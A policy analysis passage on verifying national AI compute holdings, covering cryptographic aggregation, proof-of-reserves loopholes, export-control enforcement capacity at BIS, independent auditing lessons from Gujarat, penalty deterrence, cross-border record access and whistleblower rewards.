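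Lapets, Jansen and colleagues report in *Accessible Privacy-Preserving Web-Based Data Analysis for Assessing and Addressing Economic Inequalities* that the 2017 study covered 114 companies and 166,705 employees, about 16% of the area's workforce. The study found that white women earned 75 cents for every dollar a white man earned. Participation was voluntary. The Boston Women's Workforce Council (2018), which ran the study, had signed up more than 225 companies, so about half were missing from the data, though some may have joined too late to take part. Boston University's *Gender Wage Gap in Greater Boston Narrows* (2026) reports that the latest study covered 101 organisations and about 11% of employees. The gap fell from 21 cents in 2023 to 12 cents in 2025, partly because men's pay fell. The researchers couldn't explain the fall in men's pay from their data, but it may be because different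 companies took part.

Companies still had to trust the university and the council not to combine the disguised totals with the random numbers. Himmelsbach and colleagues accept that the two could do so in theory, but point out that it would ruin their reputations and expose them to legal claims. That argument seems reasonable for a pay study, but it would be much less reassuring if the two organisations were agencies of a government that wanted to know how much compute a rival had.

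Everyone also had to trust the companies' entries. Lapets and colleagues warn that one company's mistake affects the overall result and is often impossible to correct, because nobody can look for it. In a similar study of spending by nine companies, one company's entry exceeded the software's limit of about 4.3 billion. The researchers raised the limit partway through and learned nothing about the entry except that it was above the old limit.

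A compute scheme could use range proofs to catch some mistakes. For instance, P could prove that its site has enough power for the number of B200s it has sealed, without revealing either figure.

### From volunteers to a legal duty

In July 2024, Massachusetts passed a law that extended the Boston approach to employers across the state with more than 100 employees. So far, it covers headcounts by job, sex and race, but not pay. The Massachusetts Executive Office of Labor and Workforce Development's *2026 Massachusetts Workforce Data Report* (2026) shows that the data can be messy and incomplete even when reporting is compulsory. Private employers and non-profits sent 2,294 forms. The researchers could extract data from 1,962 of them, and 1,526 of those covered Massachusetts organisations. The usable forms represented about 37% of the workforce they were meant to cover.

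The state version also relied less on cryptography than the Boston one. The forms arrived as typed or handwritten documents, so the researchers had to read them before any multi-party computation could start. They kept the files on computers that were never connected to the internet and corrected large errors by hand. Employers therefore had to trust the researchers with their data, much as they would an auditor. In exchange, the researchers could find duplicates and fix mistakes, which the original design made very difficult.

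### A proposal for banks

Abbe, Khandani and Lo (2011), in *Privacy-Preserving Methods for Sharing Financial Risk Exposures*, proposed a similar method for banks after the financial crisis. Regulators wanted to add up the banks' exposures, which the banks regarded as trade secrets. In the protocol, each pair of banks exchanges random numbers. Each bank adds the numbers it received to its own figure, subtracts the ones it sent and publishes the result. The random numbers cancel out when everyone adds up the published results.

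They illustrated it with public data by calculating the combined real-estate loans of Bank of America, JPMorgan and Wells Fargo from 1986 to 2010. The banks didn't run the protocol. The proof of secrecy assumes that the banks follow the protocol and don't collude.

Abbe and colleagues acknowledge that nothing guarantees truthful inputs, so regulators would still need random examinations and severe penalties. But they argue that privacy encourages honesty, because a bank has little to gain by lying about a figure that nobody else will see. This may be true of a bank that only wants to hide its position from competitors, but the argument is weak for compute, because a developer trying to stay below a legal limit gains from reporting a lower total whether or not anyone sees the figures behind it.

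### How an exchange can pass while short of coins

Cryptocurrency exchanges are a cautionary example of what these proofs leave out. An exchange holds coins for its customers, and a "proof of reserves" is supposed to show that it has at least as many coins as it owes them.

An exchange can prove what it owes with a Merkle sum tree. The tree uses hashes, short fingerprints of data that change if the data changes. Suppose the exchange owes four customers 3, 4, 2 and 1 coins.

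1. It makes a record for each customer, containing the balance and a hash of the customer's details.
2. It joins the records in pairs. Each join contains the sum of the two balances, here 7 and 3, and a hash of both records.
3. It joins those two in the same way. The result, called the root, contains the total of 10 coins and a final hash, and the exchange publishes it.

The customer with 3 coins can check that the total includes her balance by recalculating the root. She needs only her neighbour's record, which shows 4 coins, and the other join, which shows 3. With a million customers, she would need 20 such items. The exchange proves its assets by signing a message with the secret keys that control its coins.

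Suppose the exchange owes those 10 coins but has only 6. It has two easy ways to pass. It can leave out the customer with 4 coins, which lowers the total to 6, and the other three customers' checks will still succeed. Or it can borrow 4 coins, sign for all 10 and return the borrowed ones the next day. *A Survey on the Applications of Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2024) describes both weaknesses. The proof remains mathematically valid in both cases because it covers only the accounts and coins the exchange chose to include that day.

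Both tricks would work with compute. A developer could leave out a subsidiary that rents 4,000 H100e, and its sealed figures would still add up. A financing vehicle and a cloud provider could each claim the same 10,000-chip cluster, one on 30 September and the other on 1 October. Serial numbers reported for the same date would expose the double claim, but only to someone who could compare the two lists.

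Omissions are a worse problem for compute than for exchanges. An exchange customer who checks the tree and finds her coins missing has every reason to complain, but a developer that wants to hide its compute has no reason to report being left off a provider's list.

Exchanges could solve part of their problem by publishing more detail. *LPOR* (2026) criticises older designs that publish only hashes, because outsiders can't recalculate the total. It proposes publishing every balance under a coded identifier, so that anyone can add them up. This may be acceptable for an exchange with a million customers. But a cloud provider has far fewer large customers, and many people in the industry could guess who was renting 8,000 B200s.

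### Totals that give a company away

Even when a calculation is secure, its result can reveal a company's figures, as a national total can when there are only two large providers. In the three-provider example, P can subtract its own 8,000 chips from the total and learn that Q and R supply 12,000 between them. If P and R share their figures, they can calculate Q's exactly.

Publishing a second statistic makes this worse. Abbe and colleagues suggest that banks could use their method to calculate a concentration index, which requires the sum of the squares of the companies' figures. With figures in thousands of chips, that sum is 8² + 7² + 5² = 138. P can work out that the other two figures add up to 12 and their squares to 74. Only 7 and 5 fit, so P knows both amounts, though not which provider has which.

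Baccarini, Blanton and Zou (2022), in *Understanding Information Disclosure from Secure Computation Output*, measured how much calculations like the one in the Boston study reveal about a participant. The study's designers had recommended at least five participants. For typical salary data, an attacker's uncertainty about one participant falls by less than 5% if the attacker doesn't control at least five others. Limiting the fall to 1% requires 24 others outside the attacker's control.

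Those results are probably too optimistic for compute, where a few companies are far larger than the rest. Suppose a country's total is 100,000 H100e and its two largest owners have 90,000 and 6,000. The smaller owner can subtract its own chips from the total and conclude that the larger has at most 94,000, which is within 5% of the actual number.

Repeated totals reveal more than a single one. Baccarini and colleagues found that when participants who take part in both calculations keep the same figures, the second calculation reveals least if half of the group has been replaced. Quarterly compute reports would come from nearly the same companies each time. If one company joined and the others' holdings barely changed, the total would rise by roughly the newcomer's holdings.

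Statistical offices deal with these problems in several ways:

- **Minimum numbers.** They don't publish a figure if too few companies contribute to it. The latest Boston study covered only industries with five or more companies, according to *Gender wage gap decreases by 43% in Greater Boston, but it’s complicated* (2025).
- **Dominance rules.** They also withhold a figure if one contributor could estimate another's too closely, as in the 94,000 example.
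- **Second suppressions.** Suppose a country publishes a total of 120,000 H100e, with 40,000 in the north and 30,000 in the east, and leaves out the south because only two companies own chips there. Anyone can subtract and get 50,000. The office has to leave out a second region as well, or drop the total.
- **Rounding and noise.** They round figures or change them slightly at random. Massachusetts adds noise that keeps each published headcount within 45 people of the collected figure 95% of the time.

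Adding random noise to a headcount hides each person well because one person barely changes the total. Hiding a company as large as OpenAI in a compute total would take noise about as large as its estimated 1.74 million H100e, or almost 9% of all the AI compute sold by the end of 2025. Public compute figures should therefore use broad regions and rounding.

### Which jobs cryptography can do

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates checking what companies or countries declare from making sure they have no undeclared compute. Commitments and multi-party computation help only with the first. If P seals a figure of 8,000 chips in October, it can't change the figure to 3,000 when inspectors announce a visit in November. But the seal can't prove that the 8,000 chips exist, or that P has listed every customer. Checking those things requires physical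 checks, ownership tracing and auditors with a reason to look hard.

Within one country, the most practical arrangement is for companies to send the full form to a regulator and publish commitments to the same figures. Outsiders could then confirm that the regulator's published total matches what the companies filed, without seeing the customer lists. A rounded total wouldn't match exactly, but the regulator could use a range proof to show that the exact total lies between, say, 95,000 and 105,000.

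Multi-party computation is more useful between governments that refuse to share their lists. Harack and colleagues propose that both sides run calculations on secret data in a data centre they have each inspected. They believe countries could verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing after a few years of serious work, but not today. Each side would also need evidence from outside the calculation, because the joint total would pass every cryptographic check even if one government left a military cluster out of its figures.

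## Making audits independent and false reports costly

Exposing a front company that rents P's chips for Z requires an auditor with no incentive to ignore what is in P's billing records, because neither inspections nor cryptography will reveal the arrangement. To deter it, the penalty must cost P and Z more than they expect to gain.

### How much BIS can check

BIS is the US agency closest to this work. *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (Torres, 2026) reports that it had $235 million for the 2026 fiscal year and asked Congress for $450 million for 2027. In July, the head of BIS told Congress that his enforcement officials had more cases and leads than they could handle (Kessler, 2026, *FY27 BIS Budget*). The request would expand the enforcement unit from 299 positions to 669 and increase its officials stationed abroad from 25 to 65. Avellar and Grunewald doubt that even this increase would fully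 close the gap.

BIS also has trouble keeping track of the checks it already does. In June, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026) looked at visits to buyers in China and Hong Kong after delivery. BIS selected 174 shipments for these visits in fiscal 2024, out of almost 1.8 million exports. That rate, about one in 10,000, is a poor guide to how often BIS selects AI chip shipments, because most exports are ordinary goods and BIS picks the shipments it considers risky.

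The follow-up is more worrying. Of 642 checks over five years, 99 were still open in the case system, and nobody had carried out 23 of those. In 13 cases with unsatisfactory results, staff had not put the Chinese companies on a watch list. Managers learned of the backlog from the auditors, partly because the case system can't send reminders. The goods in the 23 missed checks were worth only $1.75 million, about the price of 60 H100s. But an agency that loses track of 99 checks would struggle to follow up on thousands of mismatched compute reports every quarter.

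More agents won't solve this without better software and planning. GAO, the congressional watchdog, found that BIS had no long-term workforce plan and had last tried to write a bureau-wide one in 2016.

### Auditors hired by the importer

Private firms could do much of the checking. *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, by Grunewald and Onni Aarne for the think tank IAPS, proposes that BIS accredit audit firms and approve their inspection plans. Importers of AI chips would have to hire one of these firms, either as a licence condition or in return for an exemption from licensing. The auditor would visit data centres, count servers, inspect a few closely and report suspected violations to BIS. Accounting firms, testing companies and even chipmakers could apply for accreditation.

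The paper estimates that 70 inspections a month for every million chips would give a 95% chance of detecting a randomly chosen chip's diversion within six months. This would cost about $2.5 million a year, or 0.005% of the chips' purchase price. Roughly $3,000 a visit seems low for sending a specialist to a foreign data centre, but even ten times that cost would be only 0.05% of the purchase price.

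The 95% figure assumes that auditors visit larger sites more often. If they chose sites in proportion to size, a site with 1,000 of the million chips would have only a 34% chance of a visit in six months. This would give smugglers a reason to use small sites, so auditors would need to make some extra visits there.

BIS would still have to supervise the auditors, which the paper estimates would take 6–14 full-time staff. This is small compared with the 370 enforcement positions in the budget request, though the estimate is very uncertain.

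Importers would choose and pay their own auditors, so an auditor that reports missing servers may lose the client to a less strict competitor. BIS could penalise a firm for skipping an inspection, but would find it much harder to prove that an inspector had deliberately ignored a problem. A chipmaker acting as auditor would have another reason to be lenient, because it wants to sell the customer more chips.

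BIS has accepted this arrangement before. National Law Review's *Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Orders Company to Conduct External Audit* describes a case from about 2013 in which BIS suspended a company's fine on condition that it hire an unaffiliated auditor. The company could lose its export privileges for a year if it didn't deliver the audit within 15 months. This gave it a strong reason to get an audit done, but not necessarily to get a critical audit.

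### What happened when factories stopped choosing their auditors

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a remedy for this conflict of interest in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state had required its more polluting plants to hire certified auditors to measure their pollution three times a year and report to the regulator. Auditors needed recertification every two years, could audit a plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for filing false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit that cost roughly 40,000 to do properly, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

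The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. The researchers randomly put about half of them into a new system:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work and make a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made surprise visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The least accurate quarter of auditors got 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500.

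The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the researchers also sent the engineers to some of these plants to check how honestly those auditors were reporting.

The auditors' readings were often false. For airborne particles, auditors reported that 7% of the plants were over the legal limit, while the engineers found that 59% were. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers' readings. Across all pollutants, about 29% of audit readings falsely showed compliance.

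The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more honestly at plants under the new one. The improvement therefore came from better incentives rather than better auditors.

Pollution also fell, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of readings within the legal limit rose only from 57% to 60%, which could also be due to chance. The average depends heavily on a few extremely dirty plants, since capping the top 1% of readings roughly halves the fall.

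The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. The regulator threatened closure or cut off power in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in less than 10% of cases where it was just above the limit. The dirtiest plants therefore risked the most from an honest audit, and they were the ones that cut their pollution.

The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. But reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect.

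### What would carry over to compute

A compute regulator could copy most of this design. Chip owners would pay a fee into a central fund, the regulator would assign auditors, and a second team would recheck a fifth of the sites. At IAPS's estimated cost, the rechecks would add about $500,000 a year per million chips. Rechecking chips should be easier than rechecking smoke, because a serial number doesn't vary from day to day. But the second visit would have to come soon after the first, before anyone could move the chips.

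Rechecks would work less well for tenants, because a second auditor who reads the same forged contract will make the same mistake as the first. The recheck needs different evidence, such as Z's payments to the front company.

In Gujarat, 42 audit firms took part in the first year, but only a few firms could audit a global cloud company. The largest accounting firms may already have the company as a client for other services. Random assignment would have to exclude any that do, which might leave very few to choose from. Duflo and colleagues also suggest assigning auditors for several years in complex industries, because an auditor needs time to learn a client's books. Longer assignments would suit audits of cloud companies, but they would also give auditor and client more time to become friendly.

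Independent auditors may not help with companies that don't file at all. About 30% of the Gujarat plants submitted no audit in a typical year, and the new system made no significant difference to that share. A developer that keeps a cluster out of its records will never be assigned an auditor.

Companies could also use their own auditors to inspect suppliers. *Essays on Audit Program Design, Audit Quality, and Violation Resolution* (Palmarozzo, 2023) found that a global clothing brand's in-house auditors recorded more violations at suppliers than outside auditors did. A cloud provider could send its own staff to inspect a reseller. The comparison is limited, though, because a clothing brand is usually trying to avoid a scandal in a factory it doesn't own, while a cloud provider may be earning money from the customer that the reseller is hiding.

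### When hiding chips pays

Suppose a cloud provider secretly rents 10,000 H100s to a Chinese developer. At $2 an hour, the chips bring in about $175 million a year. If 40% of that is profit, and the provider couldn't have found another customer, it gains about $70 million a year by hiding the rental.

Concealment is unprofitable when the expected penalty, which is the penalty times the chance of detection, exceeds the gain. The table assumes a 20% chance of detection and takes its fines from three settlements that Kessler described to Congress. Those cases involved chipmaking equipment, software and electronics, not hidden compute.

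| If caught, the provider loses | Total | Expected penalty at 20% | Chance of detection needed to outweigh $70 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fine like Bosch's | $36 million | $7 million | Even certain detection is not enough |
| A fine like Cadence's | $95 million | $19 million | 74% |
| A fine like Applied Materials' | $252 million | $50 million | 28% |
| A $95 million fine and $500 million of future profit, because it can't buy new chips | $595 million | $119 million | 12% |

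Even the $252 million fine would leave the provider about $20 million better off on average. Confiscating the $70 million profit as well would add $14 million to the expected penalty, which still isn't quite enough to cancel the gain.

Fixed fines deter less as clusters grow. With 100,000 H100s, the gain would be about $700 million, and a $252 million fine wouldn't deter the provider even if detection were certain. A fine should therefore rise with the number of hidden chips. The 2018 American export control law similarly allows civil fines of up to twice the value of a transaction. At $28,200 per chip, twice the price of 10,000 H100s is $564 million. However, this is a maximum, and lawyers could argue that the relevant transaction is the rental of the chips rather than their purchase.

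Losing access to new chips is a powerful threat because a company's existing chips wear out or fall behind within a few years. The threat works best against mid-sized cloud providers that depend on Nvidia. It would be hard to believe if made against a company like Microsoft, because cutting it off would also hurt the hospitals, banks and government departments that use its cloud. A regulator needs smaller penalties for such companies, such as a ban on new chips at one site.

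Neither threat does much to deter a front company that has no assets and that its owners can replace in a week. The regulator could require large tenants without an established parent to post a bond, which they would lose if they filed a false report. Gujarat's regulator has already demanded bank guarantees from a few plants.

BIS imposed $324 million in penalties in 2025, up from $16 million in 2024, according to Kessler. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Congress that new enforcement agents would pay for themselves through fines, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). Revenue from fines is a poor way to judge the agents, because fines should fall if deterrence works.

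### Getting records out of another country

Detection is least likely abroad. American law lets BIS carry out checks and investigations outside the United States and requires people there to produce export records, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Enforcement Regulations Updated* explains. But BIS agents can't force entry to a data centre in Johor, and local law may forbid the owner from cooperating.

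Several kinds of law could get in the way:

- Singapore's banking law restricts what banks can disclose about customers, which could keep an auditor from seeing who pays for a rental.
- European privacy law limits transfers of personal data to foreign authorities. This could affect the names of a company's beneficial owners.
- China's Data Security Law forbids companies to give foreign law-enforcement bodies data stored in China without official approval. An auditor in Malaysia might therefore be unable to check who controls a tenant's Chinese parent.

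Governments may also object in principle. Malaysia has long said it recognises only UN sanctions, although it now requires permits to re-export advanced American chips. In July 2025, after American lawmakers proposed location checks for exported chips, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors.

The fastest way around these obstacles is to make access to records a condition of chip supply. BIS already attaches conditions to some sales, such as the certifications in the January rule on chips for China (Mayer Brown, 2026). A condition works even if the host country has no compute regulator, because the data centre accepts it to get the chips. But it doesn't override local law, and it provides no leverage over a data centre that uses only Huawei chips.

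Such pressure has worked in accounting. For years, China kept American inspectors from examining the audit files of many Chinese companies listed in New York. In 2020, Congress passed a law that would ban trading in a company's shares if inspectors couldn't examine its auditor for three years in a row. China agreed to inspections in August 2022, and the American audit regulator reported full access that December. Chinese companies badly wanted to keep their listings, much as cloud companies want Nvidia chips.

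Treaties between regulators take longer but can make disclosure lawful. In 2010, Congress imposed a 30% tax on many American payments to foreign banks that wouldn't report their American customers. More than 100 governments then agreed with the United States on how their banks would report, often through the local tax authority. A compute treaty could work the same way. Malaysian officials, for example, could collect the records and share them under agreed limits. Most countries would first have to decide which agency was responsible for compute.

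Countries could also accept one another's audits, so that BIS would accept an audit by an inspector accredited in Malaysia. This would be cheaper for companies and less of an affront to the host country, but it depends on both countries being equally strict. Aviation regulators discovered this with the Boeing 737 MAX. Many had relied on the American regulator's approval of the plane, but that regulator had delegated part of the work to Boeing's employees. After the plane's second crash, in 2019, European regulators insisted on their own review.

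A sensible combination would require an audit as a condition of supply but let a local firm carry it out, with BIS rechecking a sample. The Export Administration Regulations provide a precedent. Under a provision written for a special type of licence, if foreign law bars American officials from inspecting records, the foreign company must propose another way for BIS to review its compliance.

### What audits would cost the industry

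The public comment period on the November rule is still open, so the industry's formal case against it is incomplete. The main objections, already familiar, are that the rule would cause delays, lost customers and a shift to chips made outside the United States.

The complaint about delays is well founded. The Heritage Foundation's *The $122 Million That Can Protect America’s Technological Edge* counted 218 employees in the BIS division that reviews more than 30,000 licence applications a year, or nearly 140 per employee. The law firm Sheppard Mullin's *More Guards, No Guides* points out that the 2027 budget request is almost entirely for enforcement rather than licensing support. Kessler's request includes 38 positions for engineers and other technical experts, but mainly to support enforcement cases.

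No one has measured how many customers compute audits would drive away, but studies of supply-chain rules suggest that some would leave. Koetter, Ludolph and colleagues (2025) found in *The limits of local laws in global supply chains* that companies subject to checks on their suppliers mostly responded by dropping the risky ones. A chip seller could similarly refuse every small cloud provider in South-East Asia rather than investigate each one, which would hurt honest businesses.

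*No blood in my mobile* (Moreau-Kastler, 2025) studied an American rule that made companies investigate whether their minerals came from conflict areas in and around the Democratic Republic of Congo. The rule reduced the affected countries' exports of those minerals by 76%, but a quarter of that fall was trade rerouted through secretive territories. This matters for compute because the rule had a large effect despite the evasion, though some of that effect was a loss of legal trade.

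An audit costing 0.005% or even 0.05% of the purchase price is a weak reason to change supplier. Fear of American access to customer records could be a much stronger one, especially for governments. Nvidia's Jensen Huang said in May 2025 that the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years, and he blamed export controls for encouraging Chinese rivals. But those controls banned sales of good chips, so the fall doesn't show that a buyer in Malaysia would give up Nvidia's chips to avoid an audit.

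Supporters reply that audits can replace tighter restrictions. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, from rebuilding.tech, argues that easier export terms for chips with security features would keep foreign markets open to American companies without additional government spending. This is persuasive if audits earn buyers easier terms, but companies will pay for both audits and licences if BIS adds audits to the existing licence requirements.

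The new system in the Gujarat study cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of perhaps $7,300, mostly from lower pollution. The study calls these numbers far from definitive. No comparable estimate exists for compute, because there is no agreed value for discovering, say, 10,000 hidden chips.

### Corrections and whistleblowers

Heavy penalties can discourage companies from correcting their mistakes. Suppose P discovers that it left 2,000 chips out of last year's report. If the fine is $95 million whether P corrects the report or is caught, and there is a 20% chance that anyone else will notice, P's expected penalty for staying quiet is $19 million. The fine for correcting the report has to be well below that.

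The penalty for a false report that a company corrects voluntarily can't always be zero, or a company could file false reports and correct them only when an inspection seemed likely. An amnesty should therefore end once the regulator has asked about the reported figure or scheduled an inspection. It should also require a complete correction and exclude companies that repeatedly need amnesty.

BIS could start by promising not to penalise rentals from before the November rule if companies disclose them by a certain date. BIS claims that some of these rentals have needed a licence since 2023, so a data centre that discloses an old Chinese customer may be admitting to a violation. The promise would probably produce better records than the threat of penalties, especially since many companies believed those rentals were legal.

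A tip from an employee may be the only realistic way to detect a front company. Someone in P's sales department may know that Z negotiated the contract even if another name is on it. A 2025 Center for a New American Security report by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist recommended a whistleblower programme at BIS. It also recommended that chip companies let employees report smuggling anonymously, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs New AI Chip Notification Requirement, Whistleblower Program, Researchers Say* (2025).

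American securities law offers a model for rewarding whistleblowers. The SEC pays them 10–30% of the money collected in cases with penalties above $1 million. A $95 million fine would earn a whistleblower at least $9.5 million, enough to make up for a lost career. Rewards can also bring out information that secrecy laws protect. Bradley Birkenfeld, a former banker at UBS, told American authorities how the Swiss bank helped clients hide money from tax collectors. UBS paid $780 million in 2009 and handed over customer names. Birkenfeld went to prison for his part in the scheme, then received a $104 million award.

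Protecting employees abroad from retaliation is harder than paying them. In 2014, an American appeals court ruled that the securities law's ban on retaliation didn't cover a Siemens compliance officer who had worked in China. A compute law could state that its protection applies worldwide, but a Malaysian court wouldn't have to enforce it. BIS could instead make the protection a condition of chip licences. A data centre that dismissed an employee for reporting a hidden customer would then risk losing its supply of new chips.
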